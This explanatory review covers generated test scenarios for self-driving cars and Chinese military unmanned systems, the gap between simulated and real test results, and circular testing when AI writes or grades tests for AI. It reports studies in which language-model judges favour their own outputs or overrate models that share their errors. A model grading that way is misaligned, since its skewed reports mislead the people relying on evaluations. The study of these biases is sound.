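A language model could find mentions of fog in operators' notes and suggest weather as a variable to adjust for. An ordinary program would then calculate the result, which is correct only if nothing besides weather influenced both the choice of version and the outcome. If experienced operators also flew the new version more often, the analyst has to adjust for experience as well.

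Adjusting for too many variables can also mislead. Suppose the new software fails mainly because it loses sight of the target. If the model suggests "lost target" as a variable and the analyst adjusts for it, the analyst compares only flights that were alike in this respect, and the fault largely disappears from the result. Choosing the variables requires understanding how the drone works, and a model's fluent explanation may make a poor choice look reasonable.

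Jin and Bao conclude that combining language models with causal inference is one feasible route, but their abstract mentions no experiment. It therefore does not show that a language model can pick the right variables from military test records, or that adding one improves on conventional causal analysis. Researchers could check both by planting known faults in simulated trials and comparing how often the combined system, experienced analysts and a statistical program without a language model identify each fault from the same records.

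The proposal also starts largely from the technology of 2023, although it was published in May 2026. The journal received it in January 2024, and most of the access dates in its bibliography are from December 2023. The systems it cites include GPT-4 and HuggingGPT, which used ChatGPT to select and run other models. Jin and Bao added some later references, including one from 2025.

Newer models accept longer inputs and write better data analysis code, so some of the practical difficulties have probably eased since then. Choosing variables is still a problem. If nobody recorded which operator flew each drone, a better model cannot work that out from the success rates.

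### The parallel battlefield

Military authors have extended the idea of parallel testing to whole battlefields. In *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose testing unmanned systems throughout their working lives. Their architecture joins a physical, a virtual and a "cognitive" battlefield. The cognitive battlefield presumably covers how people and machines understand the situation and make decisions.

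For example, a ground robot might get stuck in mud during a field trial. Engineers would add the mud to the virtual battlefield, test new driving software there against a simulated enemy, and return the robot to the field. They would then repeat the process using the results of the second trial.

The abstract does not mention a generative model. Engineers could build every part of the architecture with older methods, though generative models might help with several parts.

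| Part of the architecture | Possible without a generative model | Possible use for one |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping between physical and virtual battlefields | Maps, sensor data and physics models | Building scenery faster |
| Games between red and blue forces, and model optimisation | Rules or reinforcement learning | An opponent driven by a language model |
| Transfer from simulation to reality | Calibration against measurements and varied simulated conditions | More realistic camera images |
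| Human-machine collaboration | Operators at ordinary controls | Spoken or written orders |
| Integrated control through the cloud | Conventional software and networks | No obvious need |
| Assessment and confidence analysis | Measurements and statistics | Drafting reports |

The most plausible role for a language model is as an opponent, because wargame research has already produced language-model opponents. Liu and colleagues say they demonstrate key supporting technologies and analyse feasibility, and they recommend steps towards implementation. This indicates that the architecture is not yet in routine use.

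Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Air Force Engineering University have a similar plan for air and missile defence. In *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense*, they propose a single digital battlefield for research, combat, testing, practical operation and training. Users would not each have to build their own, but test scenarios would have to be kept strictly separate from training data, because an air-defence system trained on them could pass by memorising them.

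Continually correcting the simulator causes the same problem as changing a wargame opponent, since a better score could come from the robot's new software or from the simulator's updated model of mud. Engineers can separate the two effects by running the old and new software in both versions of the simulator. Liu, Yu and Kuang (2025) add in *Credibility Evaluation of Parallel Simulation* that such a simulation's large scale, the complex interaction between its real and virtual parts, and its models' different levels of detail all affect how its credibility can be evaluated.

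### From papers to accepted evidence

Publication does not show that anyone uses a method, and even a test centre that uses one every day may do so only for internal checks, while a regulator continues to demand other evidence. The known examples differ considerably in how far they have got:

| Stage | Examples | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Jin and Bao's data analysis; the parallel battlefield | Researchers consider the idea worth pursuing |
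| Patent | Qiyuan Laboratory's method for testing human-machine interaction | An organisation claims rights to a method |
| Prototype | Text2Scenario; MAEI-2D | A team has run the method in experiments |
| Reported use | XPeng's video simulator; the armoured forces academy's scenario system | The developers say that people use it in their work |
| Purchase | Unconfirmed | – |
| Accepted test evidence | Unconfirmed | – |

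The academy's claim of practical applications is the closest thing to documented military use, but it comes from the people who built the system. XPeng's report is more specific, but it describes the company's work on its own cars, and no regulator's decision depends on it. One co-author of the Saimo Scenario paper has a ministry affiliation, which does not show official approval.

### What the patent covers

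*Man-machine interaction testing method and device for intelligent equipment* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test how people and intelligent equipment work together. Qiyuan Laboratory filed the application on 6 January 2026. A third-party site has a translated copy with the number CN121455345B and a publication date of 12 May 2026. The final B is China's code for a granted invention patent, and the patent's current status can be confirmed in the national patent register.

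The method first combines data about the interaction, such as speech, images, gestures and physiological signals. From these, a multimodal model estimates the person's intention and emotion, how the task is going and the quality of the interaction. A scene generator identifies the type of task, selects a template and sets its parameters. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the difficulty. After the run, an evaluation engine calculates scores, and a language model uses them to write an explanation.

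In the patent's main claim, the language model writes the explanation, while a template and parameters produce the scene. The model therefore has a smaller role than the patent's references to large models might suggest. Using a template and parameters should make the scenes easier to reproduce than free-form text or video, provided the laboratory saves the settings.

Changing the difficulty during testing makes scores hard to compare. Suppose two operators each complete 80% of their tasks, but the system hides 20% of the information from the first and 50% from the second. The second has performed better, because the conditions were harder, but an uncorrected score would rate them equally. A fair comparison needs either a fixed set of scenes for everyone or a formula that accounts for difficulty. The claims include a comprehensive score but give no such formula.

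The patent also lists command systems, industrial robots and traffic control as fields for this kind of testing, so it is not specifically a weapons patent. It describes a method in some detail, but it does not establish that the laboratory has built the system, that its scores are accurate or that any test centre has bought it.

### Test organisations, procurement and standards

Some test organisations publish on simulation. Xue and Pan of ASN UAV Test Jingbian, a drone-testing company, wrote *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*. LVC (live, virtual and constructive) simulation combines real equipment, people operating simulators, and forces simulated entirely by computer. Xue and Pan argue that virtual experiments can make up for shortcomings of physical ones and improve safety and efficiency.

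Researchers from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment contributed to *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review of how to test AI for air combat. Both publications show that test organisations are interested in simulation or in testing AI, but this does not imply that they accept scenarios from a generative model. For example, a combined platform can run entirely on scenarios that engineers write by hand.

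A procurement notice would be stronger evidence of adoption, particularly if it named a generator and set delivery conditions. It is unconfirmed whether Chinese test centres issued such notices in 2025 or 2026. Even a purchase would not show how a centre uses the product. The centre might use the generator to train staff or explore ideas, and still base its verdicts on scenarios from human experts.

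Standards could settle this more directly by stating which scenarios count. CICC, the institute behind the design standard for wargame systems, issued two relevant group standards on 29 September 2025, effective the same day. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (CICC, 2025), T/CICC 02008-2025, sets out an overall process for verification testing. A companion standard, T/CICC 02007-2025, covers the evaluation of effectiveness. Group standards come from associations and are generally voluntary, so neither is a military acceptance rule. It is unconfirmed whether either standard, or China's national military standards, address generated scenarios.

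For road vehicles, the mandatory standard that takes effect in July 2027 requires tests in simulation, on a test ground and on real roads. It remains unconfirmed whether its detailed provisions accept, restrict or ignore scenarios from generative models. If manufacturers may use such scenarios, they could help meet the simulation requirement, but the car would still have to pass the other two tests.

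## Whether generated tests resemble the real world

A regulator that accepts generated scenarios as evidence needs to know whether a car that passes them would also pass on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can be easier than reality and miss real failures, which creates false confidence. It can also produce failures of its own, and these false alarms leave engineers looking for faults that the car does not have.

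### Five questions about one scene

People who call a generated test realistic may mean any of five things, and each needs its own check.

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the file run? | Load it in the simulator and run it to the end |
| Does it match the request? | List the requested actors, actions and conditions beforehand, then compare the list with the finished scene |
| Are its motions and sensor signals physically possible? | Compare speeds and accelerations with what grip and human bodies allow, and look for objects that change shape or pass through each other |
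| Does it occur about as often as in reality? | Count comparable events per kilometre in recorded traffic and in the generator's output |
| Does the system under test respond as it would to the real equivalent? | Run the same software on matched real and generated versions |

For the third question, *WorldModelBench* (2025) offers five yes-or-no checks on a video: objects should not move without a force, solids should keep their shape, liquids should flow naturally, objects should not pass through each other, and nothing should float. The first is a loose version of Newton's law, since a coasting car keeps moving with nothing pushing it. A clip can pass all five checks and still show a car stopping in half the distance it would really need.

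Suppose a video generator produces the scene with the pedestrian behind the parked bus, and the scene passes the first three checks. The file loads, and the video contains the bus, the rain and the pedestrian, who steps out when the car is 22 metres away. She walks at an ordinary 1.4 m/s, the car brakes no harder than a wet road allows, and a real camera could have recorded every frame.

In this generator's output, however, a pedestrian steps out beside one in three parked buses, compared with one in 5,000 in recorded traffic. The generated rain also blurs her outline less than real rain would, so the software detects her half a second sooner. In the simulator, the car reacts within half a second and stops about four metres short of her. On a real street, it would take a second to react, travel 5.6 metres further before braking, and hit her at about 14 km/h.

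Generating scenarios at the wrong frequency matters only if someone uses the results to calculate a failure rate. A wrong response is a worse error because a car that would have hit someone passes the test.

### The response gap

The response gap is the difference between a system's measured performance on matched real and generated cases. Let rᵢ be 1 if the system passes the real version of case i and 0 if it fails, and let gᵢ be the same for the generated version. Over n pairs, the gap is

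G = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − rᵢ).

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. A tester should therefore also report the share of pairs with different verdicts,

D = (1/n) Σ |gᵢ − rᵢ|.

The following table compares three invented generators. Each one copies the same 100 real cases, of which the car passes 90.

| Generator | Passes both versions | Passes only the generated one | Passes only the real one | Fails both | G | D |
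|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 8 | 2 | 2 | +6 points | 10% |
| B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With B and C, the car passes 90% of the generated cases, the same rate as on the road. But B reproduces all ten real failures, while C reproduces none and adds ten false alarms. A has the largest gap but is still more useful than C because it reveals two of the real failures.

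High agreement between generated and real verdicts is also weaker evidence of realism when failures are rare. If both sets of tests had a 90% pass rate and their verdicts were unrelated, the verdicts would still match in about 82% of pairs.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares rendered scenes with real ones for models that describe what is inside a car. The team drew rendered scenes at random from both passed and failed tests and rebuilt them in a real vehicle, using a real phone, drinks can and baby seat, and a doll for the baby, which gave 53 pairs of images. The model was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared. The study concludes that simulation is a reliable proxy for early validation, which seems fair for objects such as drinks cans that are easy to reproduce. Rebuilding a near-collision is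 much harder, so studies of driving usually start from a real recording and generate a copy of it.

### What video models learn about physics

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a study led by ByteDance, tested whether a video model can learn physical laws from video alone. The team trained generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional videos from a physics simulator. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. The model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program then measured how fast the balls moved.

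The models performed almost perfectly on balls with speeds and sizes inside the training range. In the constant-speed task, a model with 310 million parameters trained on three million videos had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error the measuring program itself made on correct videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

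Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn around for no reason. When all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, a red square could turn into a ball.

The models performed better on new combinations of familiar objects. In videos with four objects drawn from eight types, the share that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 0.6 million to 6 million videos. The number of combinations in the training set also grew, from 6 to 60, so the added variety may have helped as much as the additional videos.

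This suggests that a generator may combine a parked bus, rain and a pedestrian well if its training data contain plenty of each, but is more likely to go wrong with a road more slippery than any in the data. However, the study is old, and its models were tiny and handled only coloured shapes, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current generators.

The 2026 survey *World Models* concludes that video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. *VehDyn*, also from 2026, tested how well 12 video models follow physics when they generate a single car. CARLA rendered the reference videos, and CarSim, a specialised vehicle dynamics program, calculated the car's motion. The team varied vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and grip independently, so it could check whether a generated car takes longer to stop on a slippery road.

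One of its tests uses the limit that grip sets on a car's combined braking and cornering,

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where aₓ and a_y are the accelerations along and across the car, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. With μ = 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s². The reference videos stayed within the limit, allowing a small tolerance, in 90% of frames, presumably because estimating acceleration from video introduces errors. The best generator managed 73.8%.

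Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference on the path the car followed. On dynamics, which combines the grip limit with the response to changed conditions, DrivingWorld reached 91.6% of the reference score, and nine models reached 78% or less. DrivingWorld had an advantage because the driving models received the intended path, while the general models worked from an image and a caption. The CarSim reference is itself simulated, and the team lists validation against real driving as future work.

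Crashes are harder still. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, reconstructed the vehicles' motion from generated crash videos and checked whether total momentum stayed the same through the impact. Their measure is

J = |p_after − p_before| / Σ mᵢ|vᵢ|,

where p is total momentum, and mᵢ and vᵢ are each vehicle's mass and its velocity before the impact. If a car at 10 m/s hits an identical stationary car and both move off at 5 m/s, J is 0. If both stop dead, J is 1. A second measure records any increase in kinetic energy, which a collision cannot create.

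| Videos | Momentum error | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference crashes | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Hailuo, Seedance and Wan come from Chinese companies. Hailuo and Seedance do about as well as Google's Veo on both measures. Wan does slightly worse, but the team used 344 scenes to test it and the other open models, and only 116 for the three closed models.

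The scores are hard to interpret because a clip in which the vehicles never touch automatically gets a 1 for both momentum error and energy gain. If two thirds of Seedance's clips contained no contact and the rest were as good as the reference, its momentum error would still be about 0.77 and its energy gain about 0.75. Much of the apparent physics problem could therefore come from clips that lack the requested crash. Some clips do break physical laws, though. In one from Hailuo, a truck's sideways momentum disappears on impact, and in one from Seedance, a police car's rotation reverses after contact.

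For most driving tests, the braking results in VehDyn matter more than these, because the verdict depends on whether the vehicles collide, not on what happens afterwards.

### Real and generated versions of the same drive

Liang and colleagues found that when programs trained on real recordings were run on generated video, their accuracy in detecting or outlining objects could fall by 30–50%, even when the video looked good. The drop that Yang and colleagues measured in UniAD's object detection with DriveArena's images is within this range, but it hardly showed in the driving score.

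*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a closer match. It tests planners in a world model that generates the front camera's view. The team gave a planner real frames and the world model's versions of them. The positions it planned for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0% of frames.

These figures are good, but the median does not show the worst cases, and one wrong decision to keep going can determine a test's result. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 38 times in a 20-second run. If 1% of its decisions differed at random, about a third of such runs would contain at least one different decision. The differences probably cluster in difficult scenes, which are the ones testers care about. The comparison also starts from real frames, so it does not cover the errors that build up when a generator continues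 from its own output.

The same team also ran a human driver's recorded path through all 90 test events in the simulator, and the path completed every one. This helps rule out impassable events as the cause of a planner's failure, which the UniAD experiment in DriveArena could not do.

Xiaomi compared whole software versions instead of individual frames. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, six versions of its driving policy ranked in the same order in the world model as in real-vehicle tests, for both hazardous lane changes and late braking. The reported correlations are −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because a high score is good on one scale and bad on the other. The 95% confidence interval for the strength of the lane-change correlation is wide, about 0.24 to 0.99, because Xiaomi compared only six versions.

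A reliable ranking would help Xiaomi choose which version to release. A regulator also needs to know how often each version fails, and the ranking can't show that, because a simulator that missed half of every version's failures would produce the same ranking.

Scores from different simulators are not interchangeable either. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports driving scores for UniAD of 0.69 in DriveArena, 0.73 in DrivingSphere and 0.78 in its own simulator. The paper presents the higher score as evidence of realism, partly because its simulator produces fewer false collisions than replayed traffic. Removing false collisions is an improvement, but easier traffic would also raise the score. To find out which simulator is most realistic, someone would have to compare all three scores with UniAD's real-world performance on the same routes.

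Comparisons with physical runs show that simulators can both produce failures that don't occur in reality and miss ones that do. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested two driving systems in conventional simulation, in the real world and in mixed reality, which combines physical and virtual elements. In one obstacle-avoidance scenario, an end-to-end system left the road in every simulated run but in none of the real ones. In another comparison, the simulator showed no failures, while the mixed-reality setup produced four in eight runs, closely matching the real outcomes.

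These simulators were not generative, but better images can narrow such gaps. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system's simulated path was closer to its real-world path when it received images from a reconstruction of the real place instead of CARLA's graphics. The team made three runs in each setting and calls the results preliminary.

### Why good pictures are weak evidence

At 22 metres, an adult fills less than 0.1% of a 1280 × 704 image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view. If the generator draws the person badly or leaves them out, the test result may change while a quality score for the whole image hardly changes. Human viewers can also miss errors that affect the result, because they notice flicker and strange colours more easily than a stopping distance that is five metres too short.

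*VehDyn* found only a weak relation between visual quality and correct vehicle motion. Of the 12 models, LTX-Video 2.5 ranked first on the visual measures and third on motion. DrivingWorld ranked first on motion but ninth on the visual measures, with a Fréchet Video Distance of 507 compared with 224 for LTX-Video.

Usefulness for training is also a poor guide to realism. *Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation* (2024) retrained the second stage of UniAD on different mixtures of data. The collision rate was 0.34 with real data and 0.50 with generated clips alone, which suggests that the clips differed from reality in ways that mattered. Yet adding generated clips to the real data lowered the rate to 0.27, while adding more real data raised it to 0.38. Varied but slightly wrong images can evidently make good training material, but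 the same errors could change the result of a test.

Researchers still measure test inputs far more often than whether the vehicle passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass-or-fail or disengagement rates. The review excluded industrial reports, so companies may have better data.

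### Fidelity only where the verdict depends on it

A generated test needs to resemble the real world only in the features that affect its verdict. For example, the advertisement on a bus can be gibberish, and the shops behind it need not exist in any city. Every simulator relies on this principle, but it is difficult to know which features matter.

The margin by which a system passes gives a first indication of whether an image fault could have changed the result. In the bus scene, the car stops about four metres short of the pedestrian, a distance it covers in a little over a third of a second at 40 km/h. Any image fault that makes the software detect her more than a third of a second too early can therefore turn a failure into a pass. If she stepped out when the car was 40 metres away, the same fault would be harmless. Real trials are most valuable for scenes that the system narrowly passes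 or fails.

Testers can also change one feature and keep the rest the same. *RECAST* (2026) kept the same planner and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicle. The closed-loop results changed, so the vehicle's appearance matters for that planner. The experiment can't show which version gives the correct result, because that requires a real-world run.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compares how a single feature affects a vision model's score on real and generated images. No dataset of real scenes precisely matched the generated ones, so the researchers covered one car with another to varying degrees, in both real photographs and generated images, and recorded how the score changed. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.91.

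This method is practical when exact pairs are unavailable, but rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If covering most of a car lowered the score by 5% in generated images and by 50% in real ones, the correlation could still be perfect.

Both methods are limited to features that somebody thought to vary. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers ran Baidu's Apollo software in simulation and on a test track, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. They suspected that the simulator had not properly modelled a slight uphill slope. They also warned that small rendering details might change what Apollo's perception software detects, and that such effects are hard to quantify.

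Nobody can fully list the features that a system trained on data relies on, and each software update may change them. Matched pairs can reveal a problem that nobody listed, because they compare the verdicts directly. The tester should choose some pairs at random, so that they do not merely repeat the developer's assumptions, and rerun them after major updates. Even if 100 random pairs produced no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

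Paired comparisons show that a gap exists between simulated and real tests, but not what causes it. To find the cause, researchers have to trace an error from the images through the car's behaviour to the outcome. Only 61 of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues report measures from more than one of these stages, and the review finds that even such measures do not establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

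### Combat without a real reference

Testers can compare a generated street with footage of a real one, but in combat simulation they can make such comparisons only for parts of the scene. A test centre can check that a scenario file loads, compare it with the operational document, and measure how fast a vehicle crosses mud or how a missile flies. The vehicle and missile measurements require live trials, as in the missile study by Jia and colleagues.

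Answering the questions about frequency and response requires data that may not exist. To estimate how often an enemy will retreat, hide or attack a drone, researchers need records of many comparable engagements, and there are none for a future opponent with new equipment. To measure the response gap, they also need the system's results in real battles, but equipment still under evaluation has usually not been used in battle. Without those results, rᵢ is missing from every pair and researchers cannot calculate G or D.

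Exercises can fill part of the gap, since they involve real crews, radios and terrain. But the participants know that nobody is trying to kill them, so they may hold a position they would abandon under fire. Records of past wars reflect how people behaved in real danger, but each battle happened only once, with older equipment, and the accounts are often incomplete. A simulator that reproduces the known outcome may still rely on wrong assumptions, because many combinations of assumptions can lead to the same result.

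Officers' opinions are useful for rejecting absurd behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of how often a plausible action would occur, particularly if the officers have never fought the opponent.

Without reference data, a tester can still report what the verdict depends on. In the earlier example, a reconnaissance drone survives 90% of runs against an enemy that stays in its positions and 40% against one that hunts it. If the requirement is 75% survival, the drone meets it only if at least 70% of enemies stay in their positions. Reporting that threshold lets commanders discuss whether it is likely to be met, and is more honest than giving them a single survival rate based on an invented mixture of enemies.

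This threshold still depends on the simulator's two survival rates. If real drones are louder than simulated ones and only 20% survive against a hunting enemy, at least 79% of enemies would have to stay put. Measuring the drone's noise on a test range could reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show how well frightened or tired soldiers listen for it.

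## Circularity when AI generates the tests for AI

Circularity is the loss of independent evidence when the test generator or grader shares data, assumptions or errors with the system under test. It can occur even when every generated scene is accurate. Suppose a generator draws buses, rain and pedestrians perfectly but never puts an overturned lorry across the road, and the car's software wasn't trained on one either. The car passes the whole test, but the result doesn't show whether it can handle an overturned lorry.

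### Four routes to a circular test

Testing can become circular when the test generator and the driving model share training data or a base model. In DriveArena, Yang and colleagues trained the image generator on nuScenes and tested UniAD with its published weights, which were probably also trained on nuScenes. If so, both models would share the dataset's gaps. UniAD still completed only about 14% of its routes, so the overlap did not make the test easy. One likely reason is that a rule-based traffic simulator supplied new situations.

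ZYT-World could lead to a subtler form of sharing because its training layouts come from the cars' own perception software. If that software overlooks half-hidden pedestrians, the layouts will mostly contain boxes for pedestrians in plain view. A tester who requests a pedestrian would then tend to get one that the software can detect. The ZYT team did not test a driving system, so this is a risk in the design rather than a fault in their results.

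If one model both writes and grades a test, the same error can affect both steps. A model that has wrongly learned that cars may overtake a stopped school bus could write a scenario with such a bus and then give a passing grade to the car that overtakes it. Zhu and colleagues at Jilin use one model to set up scenarios and write the report, but an ordinary program calculates the scores from the recorded motion. Their knowledge quiz came closer to self-grading, because GPT-3.5 took the quiz and also shared the grading with ten testing professionals. GPT-3.5 ranked first on standards and regulations, which the team attributes to its size and access to outside material. Separate human and model grades would show whether self-grading also helped.

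In LLM-attacker, Mei and colleagues tested some driving policies on attacks from the same generator used in their training. They trained the policies on 385 recorded scenes, with or without attacks generated from those scenes, and tested them on 100 other recorded scenes, both unaltered and with attacks. The language model's function picked the attackers in all the attacked test scenes. The table gives crash rates.

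| Training data | Unaltered scenes | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Plus attacks, two attackers picked by the kinetic field | 19.5% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Plus attacks, two attackers picked by the language model's function | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

The policy in the last row had trained on the same kind of attack that it met in the test, so familiarity may explain part of its advantage there. Familiarity can't explain its result on the unaltered scenes, where its crash rate was 61% lower than with training on recordings alone. The policy evidently learned more than how to beat one generator, although all the scenes came from one dataset and one simulator. Also testing the policies against attackers picked by the kinetic field would have measured the effect of familiarity directly.

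Xiaomi trained its world model partly on crashes from other simulators and hazards from a video generator. It validated the model by comparing the model's rankings of software versions with real-vehicle tests, which avoids the circularity of checking it against more clips from those sources. XPeng judged its simulator by whether its driving software planned similar paths on real and generated video. That comparison would be weaker if the software had already trained in the simulator and adapted to its images, but whether this happened is unconfirmed.

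DriveArena is close to circular, because Yang and colleagues used UniAD both to check the generated images and as the system under test. The check could not reveal image faults that UniAD ignores. UniAD's planned paths had a slightly lower collision rate on the generated images (0.24%) than on the real ones (0.29%). The team notes that a few measures were better than on the real recordings, but a faithful copy should produce the same collision rate.

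### What a coverage figure can hide

Suppose a system fails on 10 of 100 hazard types, and a generator covers 80 of the 100. If coverage is unrelated to the failures, the generator covers about 8 of the 10 failing types and misses about 2. But it might cover only 3 of the failing types and 77 of the other 90. Reported coverage would still be 80%, although the test would miss 7 failing types.

| | Coverage unrelated to failures | Coverage avoids failures |
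|---|---|---|
| Types covered | 80 | 80 |
| Failures found | 8 | 3 |
| Failure rate in the test | 10% | 3.75% |
| Failures missed | 2 | 7 |
| Failure rate among the 20 uncovered types | 10% | 35% |

Chance alone would cause seven or more misses only about once in 2,500 cases. A shared cause could easily produce that many, for example if the same hazards are missing from the training data of both the generator and the system. Engineers who then fix the three known failures would see the system pass all 80 types, even though seven failures remained.

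The tester needs to know what share of the failing types the tests cover, which is 30% here, but can't calculate it without learning of failures from some other source. This share can also be higher than the overall coverage. An adversarial search could reach all ten failing types while covering only 80% of types overall.

Reported coverage also depends on who lists the 100 types. If the generator's own language model writes the list and omits the 20 types it would never generate, reported coverage rises to 100%.

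### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the results is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. This works well only if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already gone through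 several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. If failures were independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same test would be

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

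In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs, and all the common faults the researchers had analysed appeared at both universities. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

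The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application and do not claim that multi-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

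The experiment is also relevant to grading, because some engineers had proposed running two versions on many inputs and accepting every result on which they agreed. Each version then serves as the other's test oracle, so a mistake they share counts as correct. The idea has returned now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

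### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
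| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

This measure leaves out questions that either model got right, so two models can't score highly just by being accurate. Some of the agreement may come from wrong options that would also fool people. The cause hardly matters to a tester, because a second model that chooses the same wrong option can't catch the first one's error.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. After allowing for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still shared more errors. Using a better model as the grader may therefore make the grader less independent of a good system under test.

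Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together. Excluding questions whose answers may have leaked into training data left it almost unchanged, at 0.78. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, citing earlier research. A surprising event makes all well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the comparison would be stronger if people had answered the same questions.

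### Models that grade models

Shared errors raise a model's score even if the judge favors no model. Suppose the judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the graded model answers 600 correctly, with both right on 550 and both wrong on 150. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, so it accepts the 550 and any wrong answers the two share. If a third of the 150 match, the model scores 550 + 50 = 600, which happens to be its true score. If 60% match, it scores 640.

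Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used leading models on Helm as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

A separate problem is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting such biases, compared models' ratings of their own answers with the ratings from other judges. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts, and from −21% to +56% on the researchers' own data. Because some models overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, a tester can't apply one standard correction to all of them.

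The closest parallel to scenario generation comes from tests for computer code. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xi'an Jiaotong University examined LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tests rely heavily on language models. They took model-written programs that had passed its tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

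In the same study, three open models wrote 50 tests per problem, and these were run against wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every known wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. Model-written programs passed the models' own tests much more easily than the official contest tests.

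That last result alone does not establish a shared blind spot, because weak tests would let any program through. Better evidence comes from benchmarks built mainly from model-generated data, which missed human mistakes far more often than model mistakes. The human mistakes were also more varied than the models' mistakes, which formed tight clusters. Human mistakes may be harder to catch, but a test suite that misses them is still incomplete.

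### What carries over to driving and combat

The recent experiments used exam questions, forecasts and short programs. Nobody can use their percentages to estimate how often a scenario generator omits the hazards that a car handles badly, because a car's planner usually isn't a language model and a generator's typical error is a missing scenario rather than a wrong answer.

The causes of shared weaknesses apply to AI-generated tests better than the numbers do. Overturned lorries are rare in any company's recordings, so two companies with separate data may both lack examples. A pedestrian half hidden by a bus in heavy rain is hard for a generator to draw and for a driving system to detect. The two can therefore share weaknesses without sharing any data, as the programmers at two universities did.

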